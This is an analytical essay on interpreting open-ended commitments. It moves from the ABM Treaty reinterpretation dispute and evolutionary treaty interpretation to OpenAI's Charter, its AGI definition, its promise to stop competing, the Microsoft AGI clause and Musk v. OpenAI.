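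Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, considered this a strong argument. He pointed out that several other Agreed Statements created new obligations, such as a minimum distance of 1,300 kilometres between a country's two ABM sites, so Statement D probably did more than repeat the treaty. Because the delegations agreed on Statement D when they concluded the treaty, it is part of the context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and any interpretation of the treaty must take it into account.

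Statement D's reference to systems being "created" gave Sofaer's side another argument. Paul Nitze had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control. In his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1985), he noted that both governments accepted that creating a weapon could include developing and testing it. Statement D might therefore mean that the parties would test new weapons first and negotiate about deployment afterwards.

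Sofaer's most basic argument was that a treaty obligation has to bind both sides, and so needs the consent of both. The Soviet delegation had resisted limits on unknown technologies and had rejected an American clause banning "other devices" that could do the work of the listed components. If the Soviet Union had never promised not to test weapons based on such technologies, the United States could not have held it to that promise. Irish thought that when two parties sincerely understand an unclear text differently, each is bound only by the minimum that both accepted, which here was a ban on deployment without further agreement. He would have favoured the narrow reading without Statement D, but concluded that the broad one was more plausible on the whole text and the public record.

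### The case for the narrow reading

The broad reading gives the word "currently" little meaning. If the drafters had meant to cover only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, they could have written "consisting of". Adding "currently" suggests that a system could still be an ABM system if its components changed. Irish objected, correctly, that "including" would have made this clearer. But Statement D uses the phrase "ABM systems" for systems whose components are substitutes for the listed ones. On the broad reading, "ABM system" must have a narrower meaning in Article II than in a statement initialled the same day.

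Supporters of the narrow reading could also explain why Statement D existed. The American military chiefs had insisted on keeping the right to develop and test fixed land-based lasers, so one country might someday have a working laser on the ground. Statement D confirmed that this country could not deploy the laser until both countries had agreed on limits. The statement's opening words, which the American side had asked for, tie it to Article III's ban on deployment. That would explain why it does not mention testing.

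Irish replied that Statement D still repeated a ban Article III already contained. He was right, but negotiators may well repeat a promise they fear the other side will evade. The Vienna Convention has no rule that every clause must add something new. Its drafters left such maxims to the interpreter's judgement because their usefulness depends on the case.

The treaty's purpose also favours the narrow reading, though less decisively than that reading's supporters claimed. They argued that the treaty could not last indefinitely, as intended, if every later invention escaped it. But even under the broad reading, neither country could deploy a new system without the other's agreement. The better argument is that a country that has finished testing a shield in space may be able to deploy it quickly, so its rival has to start preparing before the tests are finished. Article V bans development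 and testing as well as deployment, which would make little sense if only finished defences mattered.

John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972, made a different argument based on the treaty's purpose. The Soviet Union's strength was producing existing weapons in large numbers, while the United States was stronger in new technology. He thought it absurd that the Soviet Union would have accepted a permanent ban on its own strength and left the Americans free to develop theirs. But the American side had pressed for limits on new technology over Soviet resistance, so his argument is a poor guide to what the negotiators wanted.

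Later practice was much stronger evidence. According to De Tar, the US arms control agency told Congress every year from 1978 to 1985 that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems. Nitze confirmed that, until McFarlane's television appearance, officials had told Congress and America's allies that Article V covered new technologies. De Tar also cites a Soviet negotiator, Victor Karpov, who said in 1976 that the word "currently" was there to bring future systems under the treaty. Irish thought American officials' views had varied more in the early years. Even so, neither country had tested such a weapon in space, and in the 1980s both governments described the treaty the same way.

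Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, added evidence from the Senate's approval of the treaty in a series of studies in 1987. James Buckley, one of only two senators who voted against the treaty in 1972, had objected that it would stop the United States from developing a laser in space. Nunn found nobody in the Senate debates who had said that testing such a laser would be legal. This is mainly evidence of what the Senate believed it was approving. It is much weaker evidence of what the Soviet Union had accepted, even though a Soviet diplomat attended the hearings.

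### What the drafting record could prove

The negotiating record was secret when the argument began, and the administration released parts of it only in May 1987. Both sides searched it for support. An article in The New York Review of Books complained that the debate lacked a court's rules of evidence. Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours with the documents, said American negotiators had tried to get the narrow reading and failed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Nunn read the same record and concluded that it was unclear in places but, on balance, supported the narrow reading.

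Sofaer and Nunn disagreed, for example, about Nixon's instructions to his delegation. Nixon wanted a treaty that future systems could not circumvent, but told the negotiators not to invite a detailed discussion of them. Sofaer took this to mean the negotiators could let the matter drop if the Soviet side resisted. Nunn thought Nixon still wanted the ban but was protecting secret research on lasers and particle beams. One negotiator, Sidney Graybeal, remembered being in a "Catch 22" because he had to reach an agreement about future weapons but would be in trouble if he described any.

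The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records a discussion early that year in which Nitze and Rhinelander compared their memories. Rhinelander recalled that a working group of both delegations had agreed that Article V covered current and new technologies. Nitze, who had gone back through the record, replied that Karpov had said only that it covered future systems. That could have meant either lasers or later versions of missiles and radars, and Nitze had found nothing that made the Soviet position clear. He remarked that in 1972 no one had thought of putting mirrors in space, and that the treaty did not deal with such questions.

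De Tar thought another document was irrefutable, an analysis of the treaty that Rhinelander had written two days before the signing. It defined an ABM system to include future systems based on other physical principles. The analysis is excellent evidence of what the American delegation thought it had achieved, but it was an internal American paper that the Soviet delegation had not agreed to. A developer's private memo about what its safety framework means would have the same weakness if outsiders had relied on the published text.

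Under the Vienna rules, the negotiating record should have counted for less than it did. The administration could rely on it only by arguing that the text was ambiguous, and years of consistent practice had removed much of that ambiguity. The argument that the Soviet Union had not consented to the ban had also lost most of its force. In October 1985 the chief of the Soviet general staff wrote that Article V unambiguously banned space-based systems, whether they used existing or future technology. The Soviet Union was now insisting on the ban, whatever it had refused to accept in 1971. The available evidence favors the narrow reading, though the text was less clear than that reading's defenders maintained.

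### Problems with using the broad reading

Even Reagan's own officials found the broad reading hard to use. They wanted to change a planned space experiment, Delta 181, so that an interceptor in orbit would hit a target. In a second memorandum with the same title, Nitze (1987) went through the steps they would need to justify this:

1. The interceptor looked like an ABM interceptor missile, one of the components listed in Article II. Article V therefore banned testing it from space.
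2. To avoid Article V, the officials argued that its infrared and ultraviolet homing used "other physical principles", because the older components relied on radar.
3. But the United States was already developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had claimed that the treaty did not apply to it.
4. If the new interceptor was not an ABM interceptor missile after all, Article VI became a problem, because it prohibits giving other missiles the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles.

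Some officials proposed solving this with an even broader reading, under which a whole system would be exempt if one of its components used new principles. Nitze asked whether the United States would accept that argument if the Soviet Union put a new guidance device in the missiles around Moscow and then ignored the treaty's limits, and he thought the answer had to be no.

The administration had the same difficulty with a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American officials called it an obvious violation. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use that another Agreed Statement allowed without qualification. The United States had to read that statement in light of the whole treaty to condemn the radar, but it had to rely on the literal wording of Statement D to test lasers. Nitze warned in 1985 that a literal approach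 might not benefit the United States overall.

Each government had a reason to avoid stretching the treaty's terms, because the other could use the same arguments. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office had produced the broad reading, accepted that it would also free the Soviet Union to test the same weapons. When a company interprets its own safety framework broadly, no counterpart gains the same freedom.

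### How the dispute ended

The treaty let a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, discuss ambiguous situations and propose amendments, but neither country could outvote the other, and no court had jurisdiction over disagreements. Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov discussed a practical solution in which the two governments would agree on a list of technologies, with a performance threshold for each, and leave all testing below the thresholds unrestricted. The treaty already limited radars in a similar way, by power and antenna size. The governments set up a working group in January 1987, but it made no progress, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

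Restraint came instead from allies and Congress. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in 1972, said the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many European NATO members opposed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Reagan compromised within days. In *NSDD 192*, a directive, he called the broader reading "fully justified" but decided that SDI did not yet need it, and the programme continued under the narrow reading. By February 1987 his defence secretary was complaining that Delta 181, once designed to hit its target, had been "redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

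Senators also objected that they could never be sure what they were approving if a later president could use secret papers to depart from officials' assurances. Critics called this use of secret papers the Sofaer Doctrine. Sofaer's study accepted that some of Nixon's officials had implied to senators that the narrow reading was correct, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. When Reagan sent the Senate a new treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), senators demanded its entire negotiating record, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). Nunn would have preferred to take officials' word, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*.

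The Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, on the condition that the United States interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval. That understanding came from the text and from officials' authoritative statements to the Senate. A president who wanted a different reading would need the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan replied that such a condition could not change the president's constitutional powers.

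The broad reading of the ABM Treaty remained official policy under Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Bill Clinton's administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. In December 2001 George W. Bush, who wanted to build defences that the treaty banned under either reading, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Withdrawal was more drastic than reinterpretation, but it was done openly and gave others time to respond.

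### When a treaty's words change meaning

The narrow reading did not require any word to change its meaning, because a laser that shoots down missiles fits "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" as people understood the phrase in 1972. Evolutionary interpretation goes further by giving a term its present meaning, on the theory that the parties deliberately chose a term whose meaning could change.

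The leading case is *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2009. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan river but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would have limited Costa Rica to carrying goods. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and wanted to carry tourists. The Court accepted Costa Rica's translation and then had to decide whether to give "commerce" its 1858 meaning or its 2009 meaning.

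The court chose the present meaning of "commerce" and set two conditions for such a reading. The parties must have used a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and the treaty must last for a very long period or have no end date. Where both conditions hold, a court should presume, as a general rule, that the parties meant the term to evolve. "Commerce" was generic and Costa Rica's right was perpetual, so Costa Rica could carry paying passengers, including tourists. It could not use the right to send police boats on patrol, because patrolling is not commerce in any period.

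One objection is that this binds states to things they never accepted. Nicaragua's negotiators gave up some control of a river in exchange for other terms, and they could not have known the value of an industry that barely existed. The Court answered that they had accepted the risk of change by using an open term in a permanent treaty. That inference is fair for negotiators who thought about the future, but partly a fiction for those who did not. Bjorge (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interpretation of Treaties*, disputes the common view that the Vienna Convention's general rule eliminated the role of the parties' intention. If he is right, the presumption is legitimate only as evidence of that intention, and a court should drop it when other evidence points to a different intention.

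Two judges, Leonid Skotnikov and Gilbert Guillaume, doubted the Court's reasoning but agreed that Costa Rica could carry tourists on the river. They relied on later practice, since Costa Rican operators had been doing so for years without Nicaragua denying their right to. This approach is safer where the evidence exists, because it depends on what both states did rather than what they supposedly expected in 1858. It doesn't help with a technology so new that there has been no practice.

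An evolving meaning can also reduce a state's obligations. In 1978 the same court considered a 1931 document in which Greece had promised to take disputes to court, except those about its "territorial status". The Court read that phrase to include disputes over the continental shelf, a concept that did not exist in international law in 1931. Greece therefore could not use the promise to bring its case against Turkey.

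### Old laws of war and the nuclear bomb

In 1996, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons, a question the UN General Assembly had asked it. The basic rules of humanitarian law require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Many of these rules were older than nuclear weapons, but the Court held that they applied to all weapons, including "those of the future". The United States, Britain and Russia had accepted that the law of war governed nuclear weapons, so the Court was not imposing the rules over their objections.

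The Court readily applied the general duty to protect civilians to nuclear weapons, but it was much less willing to extend bans on particular weapons. Some states argued that radiation is a poison, so nuclear weapons violated the 1907 Hague rules against poisoned weapons. They also relied on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans poisonous gases and "analogous" materials and devices. The Court rejected these arguments because states had in practice applied both texts to weapons whose main or only effect was to poison or asphyxiate, and a nuclear weapon also kills by blast and heat.

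The general rules did not produce a clear answer. The judges split seven to seven, and the Court found by its president's casting vote that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law. It could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. A principle broad enough to cover every future weapon still leaves much to argue about when somebody has to apply it to a particular one.

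### Two ways to write for the unknown

Statement D postponed the problem. According to Nitze, the Americans wanted to close a gap but could not define technologies they did not yet understand. The Soviet side refused a general ban, so the two delegations agreed to talk later. A clause like this is easy to accept because nobody has to give up anything specific. Its usefulness depends largely on what the parties may do before they reach agreement. Under Statement D, deployment at least had to wait, but testing became the subject of the dispute because the statement did not mention it. A sentence banning tests until both sides agreed could have prevented the dispute, if the Soviet delegation had been willing to sign it.

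The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, defines what it bans by purpose instead. Article I bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no justification for peaceful purposes such as medicine. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article lists no diseases. Scientists were only beginning to learn how to combine genes from different organisms at the time, but the ban clearly covers a germ engineered as a weapon.

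Article XII of the Convention provides for a review conference that must take new scientific developments into account. Later conferences have met roughly every five years. In 1986 the parties confirmed that the ban covers artificially created agents, and in 2006 they declared that it applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields. These declarations don't change the text, but they are good evidence of the parties' shared understanding of it, and Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider that understanding. A state that disagrees has to object publicly at a scheduled conference, instead of revealing a different reading when it has a weapon to test.

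The weakness of this method is that purpose can be hard to prove. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine or a weapon, and the Convention has no inspectors to find out which. Purpose would be even harder to prove for a general-purpose AI model, because nearly everything it can do has peaceful uses. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that included genetically engineered germs. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. Nobody had needed to argue about what Article I meant, because the programme was illegal on any reading.

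The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. It also lists specific chemicals that governments must declare and its inspectors may routinely check. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the lists. The convention's definition already covered it, so the parties did not have to argue about whether the ban applied. They added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019.

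## OpenAI's Charter and the meaning of AGI

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory with no product to sell. In about a page, OpenAI stated that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It also made commitments about sharing those benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. Simon Willison, a programmer who has compared archived copies of OpenAI's web pages, found no change in the wording since at least March 2019.

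The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies what the technology would achieve, but not how it would be built. That was a good choice, because a definition tied to the methods of early 2018 would soon have been out of date. OpenAI was then best known for programs that learned video games by trial and error, and it released its first GPT language model two months after publishing the Charter. The definition covers a language model as readily as a game-playing program, provided the model performs well enough, but it is hard to decide whether a model does.

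### How much the definition leaves to judgement

"Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree, and the Charter gives no way to measure it. One system might work for a week and then wait for a manager's approval, while another might run a business for a year. The phrase could also refer either to what a system can do or to what its owner lets it do. The first reading is better, because under the second a developer could keep any system outside the definition, and so avoid its promises about AGI, by having a person approve the system's decisions.

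The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans or by what measure. A program might complete a tax return faster and more cheaply than an accountant but make more mistakes. It might also outperform a typical accountant but not a very good one. The phrase does exclude systems that only match human performance.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" can depend on whether work is measured by hours or wages. Suppose office jobs made up 45 per cent of hours worked and 60 per cent of wages. A system that was better than people at every office job but could not do physical work would meet the definition by wages and fail it by hours. The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so the total has to include jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

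Whether a system meets the definition of AGI also depends on the date used to decide which work is "economically valuable". When machines do a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and the work that keeps its value is the work machines still do badly. If "economically valuable" always takes its present meaning, a very capable system could keep falling short because the work it did well had lost its value. The International Court of Justice gave "commerce" its present meaning in the San Juan river case because that suited a permanent right, but the same method could prevent the AGI definition from ever applying. It makes more sense to count the work people did for pay before machines took it over.

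All of this is vagueness rather than a gap, because a competent reader could apply the words to a modern AI system and conclude either that it qualifies as AGI or that it doesn't. Other definitions of AGI are also vague, and they differ considerably. METR contrasts the Charter's definition with one from 1997, which referred to industrial and military operations, and with a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that divides AGI into five levels. Levels suit a technology that arrives gradually, but the Charter sets a single threshold, and several of its promises depend on where that threshold is.

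At least one promise in OpenAI's Charter covers AI that is not AGI. OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of "AI or AGI" that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A model that could hack into power stations but could not do most people's jobs would not count as AGI under the Charter, but this promise would still apply to it.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter says a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the ...".

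In March 2026 critics argued that the condition had been met. They cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. That October he set March 2028 as the target for a fully automated AI researcher. The critics also cited public rankings that placed rivals' models above OpenAI's. They reasoned that if OpenAI was probably within two years of AGI and rivals were ahead of it, at least one of those rivals probably was too.

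The argument is attractive because it relies on OpenAI's own estimates, which OpenAI can hardly dismiss as hype. But a company may set a target that it expects to miss, and an automated researcher would not by itself outperform people at most kinds of work. Rankings are even weaker evidence of which laboratory will first build a system that can do most jobs. Many of them measure which of two answers users prefer, or how models score on fixed tests, and the leader can change within weeks.

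The triggering condition also refers to one particular project's success, so AGI could be likely to arrive within two years without any project meeting the condition. Suppose three laboratories each had a 30 per cent chance of building AGI in that time, and the chances were independent. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, although none of the three would meet the condition. Real laboratories use similar methods, so their chances rise and fall together. This lowers the combined figure, but it can still be above 50 per cent. The critics therefore needed the rankings to argue that a particular project was likely to succeed.

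They also had to name a project that was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it and present it as a safety-focused company. But the Charter contains no test for either term, and OpenAI could reply that a competitor's published values are weak evidence of how it behaves.

The words "before we do" may matter more than any of this. They most naturally mean that the other project must come close before OpenAI does, so the promise would never apply if both came close at the same time or OpenAI came close first. They could also mean that the other project is on course to finish first, however close OpenAI may be. In that case, a rival's narrow lead would be enough to trigger the promise.

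The purpose of the promise favours the second reading. A race leaves the least time for safety when several laboratories are close to the goal, and under the first reading the promise would no longer apply at that point. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published before the dispute, describes the purpose in much the same way, citing the clause as a commitment to help other organisations advance safety instead of racing them at a late stage. That is good evidence, because OpenAI had no model to protect from this argument at the time.

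The Charter's general aim of technical leadership should not override OpenAI's promise to stop competing, which is more specific and covers the case in which OpenAI is no longer in front. OpenAI can point to the Charter's statement that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, which, read alone, supports continuing to compete.

The hedges "typical" and "might" qualify only the example of a trigger, while the main commitment is firm ("we commit"). OpenAI may therefore choose a somewhat different trigger, but it cannot reasonably choose one that will never occur. The need for case-by-case agreements is a more serious obstacle to the commitment, because the other project has to accept the help. American antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree to stop competing, although OpenAI could slow down on its own.

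The Charter's promise to assist a rival close to AGI also seems to assume a single leader. If several rivals were close, joining one might make the others hurry. If the least careful laboratory was one of the others, the result could be the kind of race the promise was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to revise the promise to cover several rivals, but not to act as though OpenAI had never made it.

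The Charter also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a project is close enough to AGI, safe enough or ahead. In practice OpenAI decides, and it would lose its business if it found that the condition was met. The critics showed that the condition had plausibly been met in March 2026, though they did not prove that OpenAI had broken its word. That was enough for OpenAI to owe the public an answer, either by approaching another laboratory or by explaining why none qualified.

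### Whether the 2026 principles replaced the Charter

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement under its chief executive's name (Altman, 2026). It kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI. Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and they do not include the promise to stop competing.

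In the nearest passage, OpenAI expects periods in which it will "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" until it has sufficiently solved serious safety problems, "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the Charter in that OpenAI might halt its own work regardless of who is ahead. It is otherwise weaker, because OpenAI states an expectation rather than a commitment, could collaborate with a rival while still competing against it, and gives no triggering condition, even as an example.

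heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated the statement as a rewriting of the company's principles. As a description of the change in emphasis, that is fair. But Altman did not mention the Charter, let alone withdraw it, and it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Lawyers are reluctant to infer that a later text has repealed an earlier one in silence, and usually do so only if the two cannot both stand. OpenAI can expect to collaborate with other laboratories and also be committed, in certain circumstances, to stop competing with one of them.

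In the new statement, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI had meant to abandon its best-known safety commitment, by that standard it should have said so and explained why. The better view is that the Charter stands beside the principles and that the commitment survives. Its practical value is less certain, because Altman would have to carry it out and he left it off his list of principles.

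OpenAI had shortened an official text before. American charities describe their missions in annual tax returns, and OpenAI's description once ran to several sentences. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI cut it in 2024 to one sentence that does not mention safety. Such cuts are loosely amendments, but readers have to compare versions to notice them.

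### When AGI had a price

The term AGI also appeared in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, where its meaning mattered to both sides. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when OpenAI had built it. The clause protected the mission, because no investor would own the technology that the Charter was about. It also gave OpenAI a way to cut off its largest backer's access by declaring that it had built AGI.

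The two companies later agreed on a more exact test for AGI, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarised. The agreement reportedly kept a definition much like the Charter's but added that the systems must generate maximum returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors. This figure looks more like the total OpenAI owed its backers than a measure of intelligence, so the test would be met roughly when investors could expect to be paid in full. Court findings in Musk's lawsuit put Microsoft's maximum returns at $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the 2021 one and initially $60 billion on the 2023 one, a total of $92 billion.

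A profit test is easier to verify than a comparison with human workers, and it reduced OpenAI's temptation to declare AGI early. But outside the contract it could give absurd results, since a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would fail and a modest one that sold extremely well might pass. Parties to a contract can give a word a special meaning for their own purposes, but the Charter's readers were not parties to that contract, so the financial test does not show what "AGI" means in the Charter.

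In October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would depend on the panel's finding. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged.

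Two months later, in April, the parties announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This removed most of what depended on the definition of AGI, and the experts never had to apply it. Willison concluded that the AGI clause appeared to have ended. Over seven years the parties had tried a judgement by the board, a sum of money and an outside panel, and they finally chose a fixed date, which leaves little to dispute.

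### Greg Brockman's announcement

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

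It was not clear which definition of AGI Brockman meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which mentions neither autonomy nor work. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI once defined it as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Charter's definition covers only "most" such work but requires the system to do it better than people. A model could meet one of these definitions and fail the other two.

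OpenAI's demonstrations are some evidence that Astra meets the Charter's test. Astra can operate ordinary software, lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and build a three-dimensional scene in a game engine, and it helped improve a mathematical result about prime numbers. Brockman said it could move through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed". This suggests that Astra is autonomous and broadly capable, but does not establish that it outperforms people at most paid work, much of which is physical or depends on knowing a particular workplace. Axios noted that Astra's reliability on advanced real-world tasks was still unproven. On the ordinary meaning of the Charter's words, Brockman's claim was premature, though the words are loose enough for an informed person to disagree.

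Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. That prediction is a good example of an expected application. People who expect a single moment will define AGI by a single threshold and write a promise that takes effect near it, and they will not think to provide for years in which reasonable people disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. The Charter's words do not require a sudden arrival, so they still apply if progress is gradual. But gradual progress makes it a much bigger problem that the Charter does not name anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

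The Charter gives Brockman's personal opinion as president no official effect. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have sent the matter to the expert panel, with Microsoft's revenue at stake. By September the payments no longer depended on such a declaration, so Brockman could speak freely. His remark is therefore weak evidence, since OpenAI gained publicity from it and lost nothing.

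If he was right, though, OpenAI's promise to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all would already apply. Its promise to stop competing would be harder to apply, because OpenAI would say that it had reached AGI first. Outsiders may fairly ask OpenAI to say whether AGI has arrived, and to explain either how it is meeting the commitments that come with AGI or how far the leading projects are from building it.

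### What courts can do with a founding purpose

A charity's founding purpose can bind it in law, but only if it is written into certain kinds of document or attached to certain kinds of gift. The most important document is usually the certificate of incorporation, which contains a purpose clause. OpenAI's certificate, from December 2015, committed it to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also said that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open source it "when applicable", and that the corporation was not organised for private gain. A state attorney general can sue directors who use a charity's money for something outside its purpose clause.

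OpenAI published the Charter, a separate document, more than two years after incorporating. The Charter had some indirect legal force for a time, because the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary placed its principles above any obligation to make a profit, and investors joined on those terms. That agreement stopped applying in October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

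A charitable trust can also arise from a gift. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, California law requires an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. Giving money to a hospital for its general purposes creates no trust, but giving it money to support medical research does, even though the hospital already does research. The hospital must then use the money for research.

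Trusts of this kind can last for centuries, so judges have developed two doctrines for circumstances that a donor did not foresee. The first is *cy près*, from a French phrase meaning "as near". If the donor's purpose has become impossible, impracticable, unlawful or wasteful, a court may choose another charitable purpose close to it. Francis Jackson, an abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn American opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped it. In 1867, two years after slavery ended, the highest court of Massachusetts directed the money to educating freed people and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

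The second doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how trustees run a charity without changing its purpose. The court may do this if, because of circumstances the donor did not anticipate, the change would serve that purpose better. Albert Barnes required the foundation that owned his paintings to keep them where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. In 2004 a judge let the foundation move them into the city because it was running out of money and might otherwise have failed.

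Courts do not let trustees use either doctrine merely because they have found a better use for the money. Beryl Buck left shares worth about $10 million for charitable work in Marin County, one of the richest places in California. An oil company takeover then raised their value to hundreds of millions. The foundation managing the money wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it would have done more good. In 1986 a judge refused, because it was still possible to spend the money in Marin.

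The difference between purpose and method is central to OpenAI's history. By 2017, its founders were convinced that building AGI would take far more capital than donors could provide. If remaining a nonprofit was only a method of benefiting humanity, this need for capital is the kind of unforeseen circumstance the law of deviation is meant for. But if a donor made nonprofit status a condition of the gift, it was part of the purpose, and the Buck case suggests that a court would be slow to release OpenAI from it just because another structure could raise more money.

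OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California rather than asking a court to decide between these views, and they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, reports in its *November update* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. The foundation also has the sole right to appoint the company's directors. These powers are more useful than the Charter's general language because an identifiable body can use them against a particular model, or against a danger that no one has defined.

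A board revising a document like the Charter does not have to follow either doctrine. It can replace a promise without showing that the promise has become impracticable, and the new promise need not resemble the old one. That freedom is convenient for a company in a fast-moving field, but it gives the public less protection than the beneficiaries of an ordinary charitable trust have.

### Musk v. OpenAI

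Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, tried to enforce its founding purpose in court. In February 2024, he asked a California state court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. A judge would have had to apply the definition of AGI to a real system, but Musk dropped the case that June. He sued again in August, in federal court, and this time his main argument was about the nonprofit.

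Musk claimed he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He could make little use of the Charter, because it was published two months after he left the board in February 2018, and he had already made his large quarterly donations by then. He relied instead on the purpose clause, early emails and later assurances. In September 2017, for example, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure.

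Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", since it would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. The notes are strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, but weaker evidence of the terms on which Musk had already given his money, because those terms depend on what Musk and OpenAI told each other.

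OpenAI argued that Musk had made general gifts in line with its mission, and that general gifts do not create a trust. In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she ruled that the dispute should go to trial. She rejected the idea that a donor must add special conditions when the gift already matches the charity's mission, but whether Musk had attached his two terms still had to be decided on the evidence.

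Her most useful ruling for other cases was about who may sue. She rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust. She held that Musk could, both as the person who created the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in it, even though his money had passed through intermediaries. Other courts do not have to follow her, but if they do, large donors will be able to enforce the founding promises made to them, as attorneys general already can. People who relied on a published charter but gave nothing would not gain that right.

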